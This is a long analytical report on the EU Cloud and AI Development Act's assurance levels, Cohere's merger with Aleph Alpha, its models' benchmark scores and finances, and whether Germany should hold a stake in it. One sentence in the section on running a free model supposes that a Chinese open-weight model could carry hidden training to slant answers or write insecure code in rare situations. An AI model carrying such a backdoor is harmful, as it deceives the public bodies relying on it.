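The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives dependence on foreign cloud companies as a main reason for the bill. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The bill would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the criteria for each level, and a provider must also meet the criteria for all lower levels.

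| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff and support | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that the foreign owner can't reach customer data or disrupt the service | Staff and support located in the EU | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Staff are EU citizens; support comes from EU residents | Independent auditor |
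| 4 | Not allowed | As at level 3 | Independent auditor |

At every level, the provider must be legally established in the EU, and customer data must stay there unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise. Level 4 adds a stricter cybersecurity certificate and requires the provider to keep effective control over all software components, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

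The highest tier requires EU ownership and control, EU-national staff and independence from foreign jurisdiction (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). Most of these requirements already apply at level 3, so the important step for Cohere is from level 2 to level 3.

The bill borrows its definition of "control" from the EU's defence fund, which defines it as the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. This depends partly on how the other votes are distributed, so a shareholder with 30% may have control if the rest are scattered among hundreds of small investors, while 45% may not be enough if somebody else holds 55%. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that the level a provider can realistically reach depends more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction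 than on its engineering. That seems right for level 3 and above, but engineering still matters a great deal at level 2, where a foreign-owned provider has to show that its owner is technically locked out.

### Which public work needs which level

The bill leaves each EU country to decide which activities need level 2, 3 or 4. Each country would carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law's entry into force and repeat it every two years. It would identify activities that help to preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice, policing and defence, and set one of these levels for each. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. The Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels.

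Germany would therefore have a lot of influence over where Cohere could sell. Cohere could compete for hospital administration work if the government judged level 2 sufficient, but might have to stay out if the government chose level 3. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too lax. Public bodies could also depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example when no recognised service meets their needs or when using one would be disproportionately expensive.

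European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November 2026, still listed the bill as legislation in progress. Parliament and the member states' governments both have to agree on the text and can change any of these conditions. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on lawmakers' push to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. Several EU organisations support the proposal, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

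Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. Their objection to the public-order threshold is serious because a government that classes few activities as relevant to public order can leave most of its work at level 1, where American providers would qualify fairly easily.

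The Commission has budgeted for a start-up period from 2028 to 2030, so a German ministry could sign a contract with Cohere in 2027 without meeting any of these conditions. But if a later risk assessment required a higher level than Cohere could offer, the ministry would have to move to another service within 12 months, so a sensible contract would provide for that.

### Where Cohere would fall

Cohere could meet the level 1 criteria fairly easily once its purchase of Aleph Alpha closes. Aleph Alpha, which is based in Heidelberg, would give it an establishment in the EU, and STACKIT could supply the data centres.

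To reach Level 2, Aleph Alpha's staff would have to run and support the service from within the EU, and Cohere could not use data from the service to train or fine-tune AI systems that the Toronto company operates. Cohere would also have to show that its own parent company could neither read customers' data nor switch the service off. That probably means holding the encryption keys, a full copy of the model and enough expertise in Germany to keep the service running if the Toronto company stopped cooperating. It probably also means having a licence that the Toronto company can't simply cancel. This is feasible, and Aleph Alpha had about 350 employees at the start of 2026, enough to staff such a service.

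At level 3 the Heidelberg company would fail the control test, since it would belong to Cohere Inc. in Toronto. Only a Commission decision recognising Canada could get it past that obstacle. The conditions include:

- an EU decision that Canada protects personal data adequately
- no Canadian powers to make a provider disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law
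- no Canadian measures that hold back state-of-the-art technology
- an open Canadian market for EU cloud services, with equivalent access to public contracts

Canada has had a data protection decision since 2001, but it covers only commercial organisations. Under the bill's recitals, the Commission is supposed to check for this kind of limit. The limit may not matter much for Cohere, which is a commercial organisation. Public contracts could be a bigger problem. In April, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said his country looks after its champions, and heise online gave government contracts as an example. A European cloud company that lost such a contract to Cohere might well ask whether Canada offers equivalent access. The Commission held talks about the bill with third countries including Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It did not name Canada, although the list may be incomplete.

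Recognition would not make Cohere equivalent to a European provider. Cohere would still have to prove that its Toronto headquarters couldn't interfere with the service, allow reasonable access to its code, and staff the service with EU citizens, which would exclude a Canadian engineer who had lived in Heidelberg for ten years. The Commission would also have to suspend, amend or repeal its decision if Canada stopped meeting the conditions.

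Level 4 has no exception for friendly countries, so Cohere could not reach it as a Canadian-controlled provider.

### Would a German stake change the result?

The published criteria do not mention golden shares, so the answer must be inferred. At level 3, the provider must not be controlled by a foreign country or by any "legal entity established in a third-country", such as Cohere Inc. If Cohere Inc. controls the Heidelberg company, that company fails the test, almost regardless of who owns shares in Cohere Inc.

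A special share with a veto would let Germany block certain decisions but leave Cohere's Toronto headquarters in charge of everything else. EU merger law sometimes treats a veto over a company's budget or senior appointments as joint control. Even if the same idea applied here, Germany would share control with others, and foreign control would remain.

The share could help somewhat at level 2, where a foreign-controlled provider must have both legal and technical protection against interference. If Germany's unpublished rights let it stop Cohere from withdrawing a model or closing the team that runs it, an auditor could count them as part of that protection. A right to 200 jobs in Heidelberg would be much less relevant, unless those employees could keep the service running.

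Buying 5% or 10% of Cohere would not give Germany control. A majority stake would cost at least €11.6 billion at the Series E price, even if Germany bought only from existing owners. Cohere would still not meet the EU's third level on a literal reading, because its parent would remain a Canadian legal entity. Moving the parent's incorporation to Germany would solve that problem, but it would break Cohere's promise to stay incorporated in Canada, which it made in return for up to C$1.6 billion from the Canadian government.

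A separate European subsidiary doesn't help either if Cohere Inc. controls it, but it could if someone else did. For example, Schwarz could own 51% of a new German company and appoint its managers, while Cohere owned the other 49% and licensed its models to the company for use in Europe. The company would formally be under EU control, but an auditor would still have to ask whether it could survive without Cohere, because a business that depends on one licence may have to do what the licensor wants. Germany already has a similar arrangement, in which SAP's subsidiary Delos offers Microsoft's cloud software to public authorities.

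### Selling through STACKIT

The simplest way for Cohere to avoid the control test may be to let Schwarz be the provider. Schwarz Group is German, so STACKIT should meet the EU control requirements at levels 3 and 4. The bill counts remote access to a hosted AI system as a cloud service, but its recitals exclude "the AI system itself and its underlying model" from that definition. A ministry could therefore buy a level 3 service from STACKIT that runs a Canadian model.

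Whether this would work depends on Cohere's role. If it only licenses software to STACKIT, it is a supplier, and level 3 allows software from outside the EU as long as the provider blocks remote features that someone could use for tampering. If Cohere's engineers help deliver the service under a contract with STACKIT, Cohere looks more like a subcontractor, and level 3 bars subcontractors under foreign control unless their country is recognized. The text doesn't precisely define the boundary between the two roles.

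CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects to arrangements of this kind. Its *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* warns of a loophole through which a European intermediary could "launder" a foreign-controlled service into level 2, 3 or 4. CISPE has a commercial interest in keeping foreign competitors out, but the loophole is real. Cohere's place in the more sensitive parts of the German administration may depend on whether Parliament closes it.

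Level 4 would be harder to reach, even for STACKIT. Providers apparently have to show that no foreign country effectively controls the design, development or maintenance of components, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Programmers in Toronto would presumably keep developing much of Cohere's software, so STACKIT might need the source code and the right to change it.

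### What local hosting leaves unsolved

A customer can go further and install the model on its own machines. The bill's levels would then probably not apply, because the customer would be buying software, not a cloud service. This is the best protection against the CLOUD Act. An American court can order Cohere to produce only data that Cohere has or controls, and a model running on a ministry's machines with no connection to Cohere sends it nothing. STACKIT can offer nearly the same protection, provided that Cohere has no remote access and receives no copies of users' questions. STACKIT's owner, Schwarz Group, runs Lidl supermarkets in the United States. A careful customer would ask about that link, though it is unlikely to put a German ministry's files within reach of an American court.

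Local hosting also protects customers if Cohere closes or changes owners, but only if the licence lets them keep using the model. In April Ilhan Scheer, then co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, promised European institutions AI "they can truly own" in a statement published by Schwarz Digits. But software customers usually get only a right to use a product, often for a year at a time. A ministry that wants to keep its model after a dispute needs a permanent licence and a complete copy.

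The ministry would continue to depend on Cohere for updates. Without them, the model would keep working but gradually become outdated as laws change and new security flaws emerge. Each update from Toronto, however, could change how the system behaves or contain something harmful. Levels 2 and 3 address the risk of harmful updates by requiring providers to control remote features during updates, have outsiders audit the source code of security-relevant foreign components, and keep a plan for switching if the supplier fails. Testing each version before use guards against unwanted changes in behavior, but it takes time and skilled staff.

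Any form of hosting in Germany still depends on chips from Nvidia, an American company. The four levels don't cover hardware, so a service could qualify for level 4 on American chips. Excluding hardware is practical because Europe has no comparable product, but relying on American chips seriously weakens any claim to independence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, chips already in a German data centre would keep running, but STACKIT might not get enough new ones to expand. The levels do cover Nvidia's driver software, and any provider would find it difficult to write a credible plan for replacing it.

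### The Dutch decision on Solvinity

A Dutch case shows that ownership alone can decide whether a supplier is acceptable. Solvinity is a Dutch cloud company whose systems run the digital identity service people use to log in to Dutch government websites. Kyndryl, an American IT company, wanted to buy it for about €100 million. In May 2026, the Dutch investment screening bureau blocked the purchase because of how American ownership would affect the identity service, as Stan reported.

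The sale by itself would not have moved Solvinity's servers or replaced its employees, so the company's sovereignty in the first two senses would not have changed. The Dutch authorities considered the new owner and the courts it answers to reason enough to refuse the sale.

The case doesn't imply that Germany should have refused Cohere. The Dutch were dealing with an American buyer, and Solvinity operated a system that much of the population depends on, while Aleph Alpha mainly supplies software that others can run. The case would be more relevant if an American company later bid for Cohere. German authorities using Cohere's services would then face the same question as the Dutch, but about a company in Toronto.

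### Germany as a customer of Cohere and Mistral

The government's plans to buy from Cohere may matter more to the company than its plans to invest. When the merger was announced in April, The Next Web reported that Germany was set to become an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders give a supplier steady income and reassure other customers. The publication did not give a contract value or name a ministry.

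Even as a shareholder in Cohere, the government would generally have to put contracts above about €140,000 out to competition under EU law, with some exceptions for defence and security. The new bill would give European technology a modest advantage in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to award some points for a bidder's contribution to the European cloud and AI industry, and the recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. If a French bidder got all 15 and Cohere got 7 for its research in Heidelberg, Cohere could make up the difference with a somewhat better or cheaper product. Research in Germany would therefore help Cohere compete for contracts, which may make its promises to Berlin easier to keep. The bill would also push public bodies towards open-source software, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework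 Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this a structural challenge for companies that sell proprietary products.

Germany had already announced another partnership for AI in public administration in 2025, with France, the French AI company Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company. The joint press release *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), from the German digital ministry (BMDS), sets out plans to build AI into the software authorities use to manage money, staff and purchasing. The AI would sort invoices, help civil servants draft documents and tell citizens whether they qualify for a benefit. The governments planned to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 and to introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030, under a board chaired by ministers from both countries.

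Cohere and Mistral both want to automate office work for the same authorities. The partnership is open to further "European providers", but the release does not define the term, so Cohere's eligibility would raise the same question as the EU bill. Mistral has the easier case for level 3 because it is a French company headquartered in Paris, but it shares some of Cohere's dependencies because it also has American investors and uses Nvidia chips. Having two suppliers would still serve Germany's stated goal of being able to switch, provided that ministries don't build their systems so tightly around one that switching becomes too expensive.

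### Is a Canadian partner good enough?

Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, has supported both projects. In the 2025 release he said that Germany wanted to rely on European digital solutions. heise online reported that when the companies announced their merger plan in April 2026, he joked that the combined company had "German-Canadian citizenship". His position is consistent if sovereignty means having a choice of trustworthy suppliers. The Commission's research centre defines it similarly, as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". No EU country can build everything alone, and Canada also has reasons to want alternatives to American technology.

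Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, takes the stricter view. "Europe must own its AI future, from the infrastructure to the technology", he said in the same release. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument for it is good. A friendly government can lose an election or come under pressure from a larger neighbour, and Canada's economy depends heavily on trade with the United States. If the US government demanded that Canadian companies stop serving a certain European customer, the Canadian government might find it hard to refuse. An EU government could also come under American pressure, but a supplier based in the EU would be subject to European law and courts.

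For most office work, the owner's nationality probably matters less than whether the customer has a working copy of the model and the right to keep using it. A ministry that has both is safer with a Canadian supplier than with a French one that could cut off access remotely. The stricter view is more convincing for defence and intelligence, where a service has to keep improving during a long crisis and an old copy may not be good enough.

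## How strong are Cohere's models and business?

Cohere's best model is weaker than the leading closed models and most free models of its size. Its sales are growing fast, but investors have valued the company at about 50 times its annual recurring revenue. Cohere also has software and engineers that help customers use AI inside their own systems, and a government would probably get more from these than from the models.

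### What Cohere sells

Cohere's main language model is Command A+, which it released in May 2026. Anyone can download it and use it commercially for free under the Apache 2.0 licence. It accepts text and images and works in 48 languages, including all official EU languages, according to Cohere's documentation.

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 436 gigabytes and need six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A compressed version needs only two H100s, according to 智东西's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), a Chinese trade report. A small public authority could therefore run that version on part of one server.

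Cohere's main product for office work is North, a platform for AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. North connects a model to a customer's documents and office programs. For example, if a clerk asks which building permits are overdue, one tool can search the files, a second can rank the passages by relevance, and the language model can write an answer from them.

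The current version, North 2, came out on 5 October 2026. *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) reports that it lets agents remember earlier sessions and lets administrators cap what each user or the whole organisation spends. Kerner cites surveys by his own publication, VentureBeat, in which 68% of companies had, in the previous six months, traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business information. Connecting the model properly to the company's files might fix that problem, but a better model would not.

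Customers can install North 2 in a cloud, in their own data centre or on machines with no outside connection. Cohere's *North 2* advertises that they can also use it with other developers' models. A ministry could therefore buy the platform and run a stronger model on it.

Most evidence of how well North works comes from Cohere. In a case study that 智东西 summarises, the American cloud company CoreWeave connected an earlier version of North to its customer service within 90 days and cut the time it took to resolve problems to between two and five days. CoreWeave also reorganised its own procedures, so North accounts for only part of the improvement.

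Cohere also sells tools for search, transcription, translation and reading documents, and offers a free 30-billion-parameter programming model, *North Mini Code*. Within a year it wants to launch a security product called Cohere Cyber, train a new frontier model and pursue two acquisitions, presumably Aleph Alpha and AISLE, a security company Cohere has proposed buying.

### Aleph Alpha's Kolibri

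Aleph Alpha released its own language model, Kolibri, on 3 October 2026, less than three weeks after signing the merger agreement. The company had stopped trying to outdo OpenAI two years earlier, but it trained Kolibri from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, according to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026). Kolibri works in German and English and is free to download under the same licence as Command A+.

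TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) reports that Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion per token, about a seventh as many as Command A+ uses. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 pages. Aleph Alpha aims it at organizations in regulated industries that want to run a model on their own machines.

Kumar reports that in at least part of Aleph Alpha's own evaluation, Kolibri scored above every model the company compared it with. This is weak evidence, because developers choose both the tests and the competitors in their own evaluations. No independent score for Kolibri is known. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), the model is not the best open-weight reasoning model, and its advantages are its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

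Kolibri also matters to the future of the Heidelberg research centre. In April, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, would not commit to keeping Aleph Alpha's technology. The *Aleph Alpha* entry in the directory LLM Reference lists an updated version, Kolibri 1.1, dated 23 November, so Aleph Alpha was still developing its own model three days before the news of the German stake. After the merger closes, Cohere will decide whether that work continues, unless the German guarantees cover it.

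### How Cohere's best model scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, it gave Cohere's Command A+ a score of 6, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. Command A+ was faster, taking 3.5 minutes per task against a median of 13.5.

| Model | Position on the Intelligence Index | Date |
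|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, closed) | First | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, closed) | Second | November 2026 |
| Median large open-weight model | 23 | November 2026 |
| Command A+ (Cohere, open-weight) | 6 | November 2026 |
| Command A+ on an older version of the index | 37 | May 2026 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 on an older version of the index | Same tier as Command A+ | May 2026 |

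The top two places come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models at the start of December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

In an older comparison, from May, TokenFeed placed Cohere's Command A+ level with Mistral Medium 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. The ranking doesn't show whether Cohere or Mistral has the better model now.

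Command A+'s score fell from 37 in May to 6 in November because Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, not because the model got worse. The launch score of 37 was on version 4.0 of the index, according to LabIndex. The drop reflects how much the leading models have improved, since a test stops being useful once most of them pass it.

The individual results are more useful to a buyer than the total. Opper's *Command A+*, a page from a company that sells access to models, lists 76% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 81% on a simulated telecoms help desk. But the model got only 1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long computer tasks, and 2% on a test of automating office software. The last result is awkward for Cohere because it sells North as a tool for automating office software.

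Command A+ is unusually good at admitting what it doesn't know. At launch it came first on a measure of avoiding false answers, with 86%, but answered only 9% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). In a set of 100 questions, that works out as follows:

- right answers = 9
- wrong answers = 14% of the other 91 = about 13
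- questions it declined to answer = about 78
- overall score = 9 − 13 = −4

A model like this is a poor source of facts but may suit a public authority that supplies the facts from its own files. A wrong answer about someone's pension does more harm than a message saying the model could not find the rule. Based on the tests, Germany still has little reason to choose Command A+ over other free models, except where caution, speed or a particular language matters most.

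### Revenue and customers

Cohere says its annual recurring revenue, which is what its current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year, grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, Dina reports. Cohere did not publish the amount. The last known figure is about US$240 million at the end of 2025, from an investor memo that CNBC saw. Cohere had aimed for $200 million. It declined to comment on the figures, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

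The research firm Sacra offers a starting point for estimating the current amount. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* put Cohere's recurring revenue at $150 million in October 2025, close to the start of the period in which it grew by 165%:

- recurring revenue in September 2026 = $150 million × 2.65 = about $400 million
- valuation before the new money = $20.5 billion
- ratio = $20.5 billion ÷ $400 million = about 51

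This calculation assumes that Sacra's estimate is right, that Cohere measures recurring revenue in the same way, and that growth was only slightly above 165%. It leaves out Aleph Alpha because the merger had not closed. It uses the valuation before the new money because the money investors add is cash and not part of the business they are pricing. Other assumptions change the result:

| Assumption | Ratio of valuation to recurring revenue |
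|---|---|
| Main estimate | 51 |
| The valuation and revenue both include Aleph Alpha | 46 |
| Valuation after a full Series E | 64 |
| Last published revenue figure, $240 million | 85 |

Investors already valued Cohere highly relative to its revenue in 2025. That autumn, Sacra calculated that Cohere's valuation was 46.7 times its revenue, compared with 38.5 times for OpenAI and 36.6 times for Anthropic. Both rivals were far larger, and Anthropic was also growing faster.

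Cohere's growth has probably slowed a good deal. The memo reported growth of more than 50% in every quarter of 2025. An increase from $240 million to $400 million in the first nine months of 2026 is about 18% a quarter, which would roughly double revenue in a year. The 165% figure is higher because it includes the very strong last quarter of 2025. If Cohere keeps growing at 18% a quarter, the $20.5 billion valuation will equal ten times its revenue in about two and a half years.

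The $240 million also overstates Cohere's 2025 revenue, since it projects the year-end level over twelve months. Sacra estimates that Cohere's recurring revenue rose from $62 million to $240 million during the year, so its sales were probably nearer $120 million. Aleph Alpha's €41.5 million would then be more than a quarter of the two companies' combined sales, rather than the sixth implied by the $240 million. This makes the reported 10% of the combined company look less generous to Aleph Alpha's owners.

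Cohere says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies that it had only 15 then. Its recurring revenue was $150 million at the time, so those 15 would have paid an average of $10 million each, compared with about $1.3 million per customer now. Either most of the new customers are small or Cohere changed its definition of a customer, perhaps to count only buyers of its platform. Revenue growth is therefore a better guide to the business than customer growth.

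Cohere's customers include the banks RBC and TD, the German submarine maker TKMS and Bell Canada. Bell also invested in the Series E, so at least one customer has a financial interest in Cohere's success. The amount Bell pays Cohere is not public.

Cohere promises independence from the United States but depends on American customers. According to Sacra, they provided about 55% of its revenue in 2025, down from about 85% less than a year earlier. If the share is still that high, the American government could put pressure on Cohere by threatening more than half of its sales.

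No profit figure is public. The memo gave a gross margin of 70%, so $100 of revenue left $70 after the direct costs of providing the service. Those costs usually exclude research and the training of new models, which are the largest expenses for a developer of AI models. Cohere could therefore lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year despite this margin.

### Can Cohere afford to build frontier models?

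Cohere wants to use the money from its Series E to build frontier models as an alternative to those from American and Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*. Its rounds from 2023 to 2025 raised about C$1.9 billion in total, according to 智东西's figures, and the Series E could raise more than three times that.

Cohere's larger rivals spend far more. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, the full US$5 billion of Cohere's Series E would cover six weeks of OpenAI's losses, or about three weeks of its total adjusted costs, which were about $21 billion for the quarter.

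The comparison exaggerates the difference in research budgets, because OpenAI also pays to run ChatGPT for its enormous audience. Cohere has no comparable consumer service, and many of its customers run its models on their own machines. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Cohere will not design its own chips (Nichols, 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*), which also keeps its costs down.

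Cohere's three founders published a blog post, *Who gets to build the frontier for AI*, on the day of the first close. One version of the headline on Dina's article quoted the phrase "frontier fatalism", probably the founders' term for the belief that only the richest laboratories can build leading models. Cohere's leaders have also argued against this fatalism elsewhere. Pineau told Hemmadi in April that it would be "crazy" to leave such a large market to the American giants. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Gomez argued that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control.

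These are good reasons for someone outside the United States and China to build such models, but they don't show that Cohere can. The best evidence that it might comes from a competitor. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A rough estimate of what that many operations would cost on rented H100s is:

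- useful speed of one chip, at 40% of its maximum = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second
- time needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours
- cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour = about $140 million

Cohere could pay for about 35 training runs of that size with a full Series E. If Kaplan is right, the founders have a point, because a company much smaller than OpenAI can afford the final run for a leading model.

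But the final run is only part of the expense. Researchers also need chips to run many experiments, most of which fail, to find better methods. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so Cohere would have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. Anthropic has another advantage in hiring, since investors valued it at $965 billion by July 2026, 47 times Cohere's valuation before the Series E.

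Cohere's own results weaken its case further. If methods matter more than money, a well-run smaller laboratory should be able to produce a strong model, as several Chinese companies have. VentureBeat reported that Command A+ trailed the latest Chinese open models in programming and general ability when it came out, although it did well in mathematics. Lack of money probably explains some of that gap, but Cohere also has to show that its methods are competitive. Its next frontier model will be the first real test of what it can do with the Series E money.

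### Running a free model instead

The strongest alternative for Germany is to download an open-weight model and run it on computers in the country. The government would not need to own a share in an AI company, and nobody abroad could cut off its access to the model. Around June 2026, the US government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

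The government could even use Cohere's own models this way. The Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so a later owner of Cohere could not take Command A+ or Kolibri back from people who already have a copy. The licence doesn't oblige Cohere to release its next model on the same terms, although Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, has promised to keep publishing open models.

Germany also has a publicly documented model of its own, Soofi S. A consortium of German research institutions trained the 30-billion-parameter model for German and English entirely on German computers, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026). Outsiders then found reworded questions from the science test GPQA in its training data (The Decoder, 2026), so its score on that test is unreliable. They could find the problem because the consortium had disclosed the data, which is an advantage over models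 whose training data are secret.

Running a free model costs much less than buying part of Cohere. At the same assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting 1,000 H100 chips for a year would cost about $18 million, and they could hold 500 copies of the compressed Command A+. A 5% stake in Cohere would cost more than 70 times as much. The government could sell the stake later, but it couldn't recover the rent. It doesn't need the stake to get a working model, though.

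The best free model is Chinese. Running it on a machine with no outside connection would stop it from sending data to Beijing, but its developer may have trained it to slant certain answers or to write insecure code in rare situations, and testers could miss this. A ministry might accept that risk for summarising public documents but not for defence work. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models in Raschka's comparison.

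Cohere's advantage over a free model is that it also does the work needed after installation. This includes connecting the model to old databases, limiting each clerk to the files they are allowed to open, testing new versions and fixing faults, even at weekends. With Aleph Alpha, Cohere gets engineers who already do this for German authorities. A ministry without such staff might spend more on a free model than on a paid service.

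Other companies can also do this work. STACKIT, SAP or a German IT contractor could install and support Soofi S or Kimi, and North, Cohere's platform, can run models that Cohere did not make. The German government could therefore hire Cohere for its platform and engineers, choose the model separately, and replace either when something better appears.

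## Should a government own part of an AI company?

A government can reasonably own a small part of an AI company if private investors put in most of the money and the shares give the government something a contract can't. The case for a large German stake in Cohere is weaker. Germany could get most of what it wants by buying Cohere's services, and its record as an investor gives it little reason to count on a profit.

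### The case for a public stake

Supporters want to keep the ability to train large language models at home. Few companies outside the United States and China train them, and a research team that has broken up is hard to rebuild. When he announced the investment, Mark Carney said that sovereignty depends on being able to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's release. He had warned in June 2026 that others could use foreign AI platforms against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

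According to heise online, Karsten Wildberger regards Canada as a friend, so his version of this argument doesn't require the company to be German. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, counts both countries among the states that can't match American or Chinese spending, so it makes some sense for them to share a company. But owning shares doesn't improve the models. Command A+ scores well below the median for free models of its size, and Germany could end up owning part of a company whose models its ministries would rather not use.

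The second aim is to stop promising companies from moving abroad or being sold to foreign buyers. Evan Solomon told Soltys that it is his job to give Canadian AI companies reasons not to leave, and money is an obvious one. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, annual venture capital investment in the United States is six to eight times the EU's, and European pension funds put only 0.02% of their assets into venture capital, compared with about 2% in the United States. If founders sell because they can't raise enough money at home, a public investment deals with the cause, while a veto only blocks the sale and may leave the company short of cash. Cohere, however, was raising C$7 billion from investors that included Nvidia, so this argument fits smaller companies better.

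Supporters also expect public money to attract private money. A government that buys shares may reassure investors who doubt that Cohere will win government contracts. Trinh reported that Aidan Gomez called Canada's investment "a vote of confidence". The Series E offers little evidence of this effect, because Schwarz Group had committed its money six months before Canada's announcement and several other investors already owned shares. Bell and Bullhound may have joined because Canada did, but neither has said so.

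Finally, a shareholder profits if the company does well. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often carry the risk of new technology and leave the rewards to private owners. Her example was two companies that the US Energy Department supported around 2010. Tesla borrowed $465 million and repaid it early, so taxpayers earned only interest and didn't share in the company's later growth. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt after receiving a loan guarantee of $535 million, and taxpayers lost most of the money. If the government had owned shares in both companies, its gain on Tesla could have covered its loss on Solyndra.

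Carney used the same reasoning when he said that "all Canadians will have a share in that success". If Cohere tripled in value, Canada's C$1.6 billion would become C$4.8 billion, but if Cohere failed, Canada could lose its whole investment. Germany's one-euro share would earn almost nothing either way, so the prospect of profit is an argument only for a larger stake.

### Reactions in Canada and Germany

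Canadians have argued about the investment since the day it was announced. Technology leaders and nationalists celebrated, while policy experts asked whether the government should bet so much on one company, according to Scott. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, welcomed Cohere's growth but did not see why it needed the government as a shareholder. He told McIntyre that if the terms were good, Canada's pension plans and technology investors should have supplied enough money.

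His question is a good one, since Cohere's more than 60 investors already include pension funds, according to Trinh. The government could reply that private investors care about returns and have no reason to insist on jobs in Canada. That would justify paying for the jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with Carney's description of the deal as commercial.

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what guarantees would keep Cohere's technology in Canada. Riehl reported that Jim Balsillie argued the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment. Balsillie once helped run Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry and was also a Canadian champion. In July, before the deal, Madison Lee made a different criticism from the left in Perspectives Journal's *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (2026), arguing that digital sovereignty requires long-term infrastructure instead of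 short-term commercial gains.

None of this has changed the Canadian government's plans. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, said in Ottawa that he saw the state becoming "more involved" in strategic industries. A planned C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund will buy stakes in Canadian companies and projects, and Solomon has said that Cohere won't be the last company in which the government takes a stake.

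Germany has had no comparable debate. The dpa report in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* quotes only the ministry, and no opposition party, economist, start-up association or competitor is known to have reacted to the stake. This is only weak evidence that they approve, because the stake costs one euro, its terms are secret, and the news broke just as the Bundestag was finishing the 2027 budget. A proposal to spend a billion euros would probably get a very different reception.

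### Can officials pick the right company?

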